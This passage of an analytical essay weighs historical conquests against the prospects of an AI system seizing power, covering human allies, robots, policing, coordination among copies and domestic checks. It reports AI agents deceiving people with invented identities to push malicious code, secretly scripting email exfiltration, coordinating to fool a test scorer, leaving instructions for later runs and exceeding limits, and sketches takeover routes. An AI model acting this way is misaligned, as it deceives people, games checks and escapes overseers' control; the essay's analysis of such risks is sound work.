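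Nothing like this seems to have happened yet. When outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator in November, the US homeland security secretary repeated an acquaintance's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigations pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a network short of capacity.

People may also be reluctant to use the switch. The Tlaxcalans could have stopped feeding Cortés's men, but they wanted the Spaniards' help. Companies likewise keep AI systems running because they are useful. If hospitals, banks and the army depended on the same data centres as a dangerous AI, cutting the power would hurt them too. Some American banks are preparing for a smaller version of this problem. Reuters' *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) reports that they are making backup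 plans to keep operating if they have to shut an agent down.

Robots could eventually end an AI system's dependence on human workers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. At that price, robots would be cheaper than almost any worker, but they cannot yet do most of the work. If making chips and keeping them running takes 1,000 different jobs and robots can do 990 of them, the people who do the other ten can still stop production. An AI system would still depend on people until robots could do nearly everything, including repairing other robots.

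### Would it need people to help it?

For now, a digital actor often needs a person to approve something, carry it or plug it in. During a hacking exercise, the agent that AISI tested mistakenly treated a real software project as a way into its target. It submitted malicious code, but only the project's maintainer could accept it. The agent researched the people who ran the project and used several invented identities to press for approval.

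A student in Texas, Sinan Can Demir, spotted the malicious code and warned the maintainer. Two accounts the agent had created then argued with him in public. He didn't realise they were AI, and he began to doubt his conclusions, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). He then ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was harmful, and the maintainer refused it.

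AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, and 17 of them came from one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own assessment, published in October, called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". We can infer little about ordinary use from these numbers, because AISI had deliberately opened internet access and switched off safety filters, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI also can't be sure when the agent was treating the people as real.

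Still, the agent sought human help, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The attempt failed because a stranger happened to look carefully. AISI thinks the margin was narrow in several of the cases.

The conquistadors are most relevant here because their conquests support Kokotajlo's claim that an AI system could take over without starting out as the strongest side, at least if it can find enough local allies. Today's governments have rivals too, and one of those rivals might accept an AI's help as Tlaxcala accepted Cortés's.

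A digital actor would have some advantages over Cortés. It could approach thousands of people at once without revealing its identity. Mir Jafar knew he was dealing with Clive, but Demir thought he was arguing with two other programmers. A failed expedition lost its men, as de Soto's did in Florida, but someone can restart an AI agent in minutes.

In other ways an AI's position would be worse than that of the Spanish. People who help an AI only because it has deceived them will probably stop once they find out, while the Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to fight and came back after a defeat. The Aztecs had never met anyone like the Spanish, but people build AI systems and can test them thousands of times before releasing them. The Spanish could bring reinforcements from ports that their enemies did not control, while an AI's reinforcements would be more copies of itself, which need computers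 that its opponents may own.

We also can't tell from the conquests how likely an AI is to find allies. It would have to offer potential allies something better than they could get by reporting it.

### Would it have to rule anyone?

The figures for occupation forces apply only if the occupier wants to govern. At Malaya's ratio of forces to population, policing the world would take 164 million soldiers and police. Robots could in theory do this work. If an AI started with a million robots and doubled the number every year, it would have enough in a little over seven years.

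But an empire polices people because it wants their taxes and labour, or at least wants them not to revolt. An AI system with its own robots might want only land, minerals and electricity. Governing a country of 10 million people with 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 residents would require 200,000 of them. If the AI wanted only 100 mines, factories and power stations, and each needed 100 guards, it could manage with 10,000. The number of guards would depend much more on what the AI wanted to keep than on the size of the population.

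An AI system might harm people without trying to rule them. Nationalism, guerrilla warfare and the shortage of collaborators make people harder to rule but do little to stop an attacker from harming them. Epidemics, which spread without the need for a garrison, killed far more people in Mexico than Cortés's soldiers did.

The best argument against this is that the 100 sites would not be safe among 10 million enemies. Boer guerrillas kept attacking the railways in South Africa despite the huge British army there. Power lines and water pipes are just as exposed. The argument is less reassuring because an AI might respond by killing or driving out the people nearby.

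An AI that still needs human workers has a reason not to harm them on a large scale, since doing so would cut off its own supplies. That reason ends once the AI no longer needs them. Even before then, it may not protect everyone, because the people who make chips and run power stations are a small part of the population.

### Can copies act as one?

Rulers had trouble with distant governors because the governors had aims of their own, which copies of one AI system might not have. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argues that companies become harder to coordinate as they grow, largely because people have different aims and hide information from each other. Copies that share the same values could ask each other for the truth, and whoever was in charge would not have to pay them extra or watch them to keep them honest.

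The philosopher Nick Bostrom made much the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014). He noted that an AI would have no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe or hire away, so it could more easily keep a long plan secret.

Rohin Shah, an AI researcher, replied to Dai that shared aims don't solve everything. In his experience of large companies, people were willing to follow the plan, but it was too large and complicated to understand easily. Copies that knew different things would also have to spend time informing each other. Dai answered that each part could run like a separate company, with a small centre that stepped in only when coordination was worth it. Shah came to agree that conflicting aims are the larger problem in companies. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because the economist Robin Hanson had said that even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

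Another objection is that copies may not keep the same aims. They are useful only if they can work on different tasks with different information, which may eventually lead them to different conclusions about what to do. An AI that builds specialised assistants has to make sure they share its aims, which is the same problem its human developers have with it.

A small piece of evidence that copies can diverge comes from November 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient after a reset cleared its working context. The agent never ran them. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI suspects that the cause was training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions, but isn't sure. We can't infer from one odd case how often copies diverge.

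Even rare divergence could spoil a secret plan. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of warning people, the chance that none of 700 copies does so is

0.999⁷⁰⁰ ≈ 50 percent

This assumes that the copies decide independently, which is doubtful because they are so alike. They may be similar enough that all 700 would keep quiet, but then an argument or trick that turns one of them might turn them all, a weakness that no human army has had in quite the same way.

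The Hugging Face attack is the best evidence so far about many agents acting together. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent joined in. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have. But some of the agents' joint work broke down into conflicts, and they never reached their main goal of finding a general way to fool the program that scored their tests.

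This supports Dai to some extent. OpenAI had not designed these agents to cooperate, and a system built for the purpose would presumably do better. However, the agents had good reason to work together, since they all expected the same program to score them. Some risked failing their own tests to collect information for the group, but many of those had little chance of passing anyway. Cases where copies have conflicting tasks, or where one has to give up something it could otherwise have achieved, would be more informative.

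From OpenAI's side, the agents were disobedient delegates. Nobody at the company ordered an attack on Hugging Face, just as nobody in London ordered Napier to conquer Sind. OpenAI could have reached its agents in a fraction of a second, but this speed didn't help while nobody knew what the agents were doing. AISI had a similar problem with agents in separate test runs. One left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

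The remedies resemble those that empires used on their governors. Reuters reports that American banks are limiting how long their agents can work, keeping passwords from them and recording what they do. As with governors, these measures can also make the agents less useful, because an agent with less access can do less.

### Could anyone at home stop it?

An emperor needed taxpayers to fund his wars and soldiers to fight them, and either could refuse. An AI system has no taxpayers, but the company that runs it answers to courts, customers and a government. On 16 November, for example, California sued OpenAI over the July attack. The state alleges that OpenAI has admitted to at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits, according to Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026). OpenAI disputes the claims.

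This check could fail if the people in charge wanted to use AI to seize power themselves. Forethought points out that even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, and that advanced AI could replace all of them with systems loyal to one person. Strikes and mutinies would then be much less effective. A ruler with an AI workforce would also need fewer of the deals between interest groups that Snyder blames for overexpansion, though a single ruler can overextend too.

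But replacing an army takes time, and many people would have to allow it. Forethought expects pressure to make military AI obey the law as well as its commanders, and recommends that governments buy it from several suppliers so that no one controls too much of it. Forethought also says these dangers require AI far more capable than anything available when it was writing in April 2025. AI has improved a lot since then, but no country has handed its army over to AI.

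A leader might also try to get so far ahead that opposition no longer mattered. Bostrom called this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other strengths large enough for complete world domination. Forethought thinks the first project to build AGI might gain such an advantage if its AI could then improve itself very quickly. A private company is the least likely to gain one, because its government starts with far more force and can take the company over. Forethought also allows that bottlenecks might slow progress and that competitors might soon catch up.

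Much of the disagreement is about how fast AI can change the physical world. Forethought expects that advanced AI could do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. Suppose a weapons programme takes ten years, six of thinking and four of building and testing. If AI thinks 100 times as fast, the six years shrink to about three weeks, but the programme still takes just over four years. Better designs and simulations could shorten the building and testing too, though probably not by a factor of 100.

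Four years would give other countries time to build their own systems, form alliances, cut off chip supplies or attack. They would first have to know what was going on. AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of discovering the agent's activity, but that activity had begun three days earlier.

An AI system could skip many of the slow steps if people had already built what it needed. If an army already had a million robots, an attacker that took control of them would not need years to make its own. Delays in building therefore offer the most protection while factories, power stations and weapons still need people to operate them.
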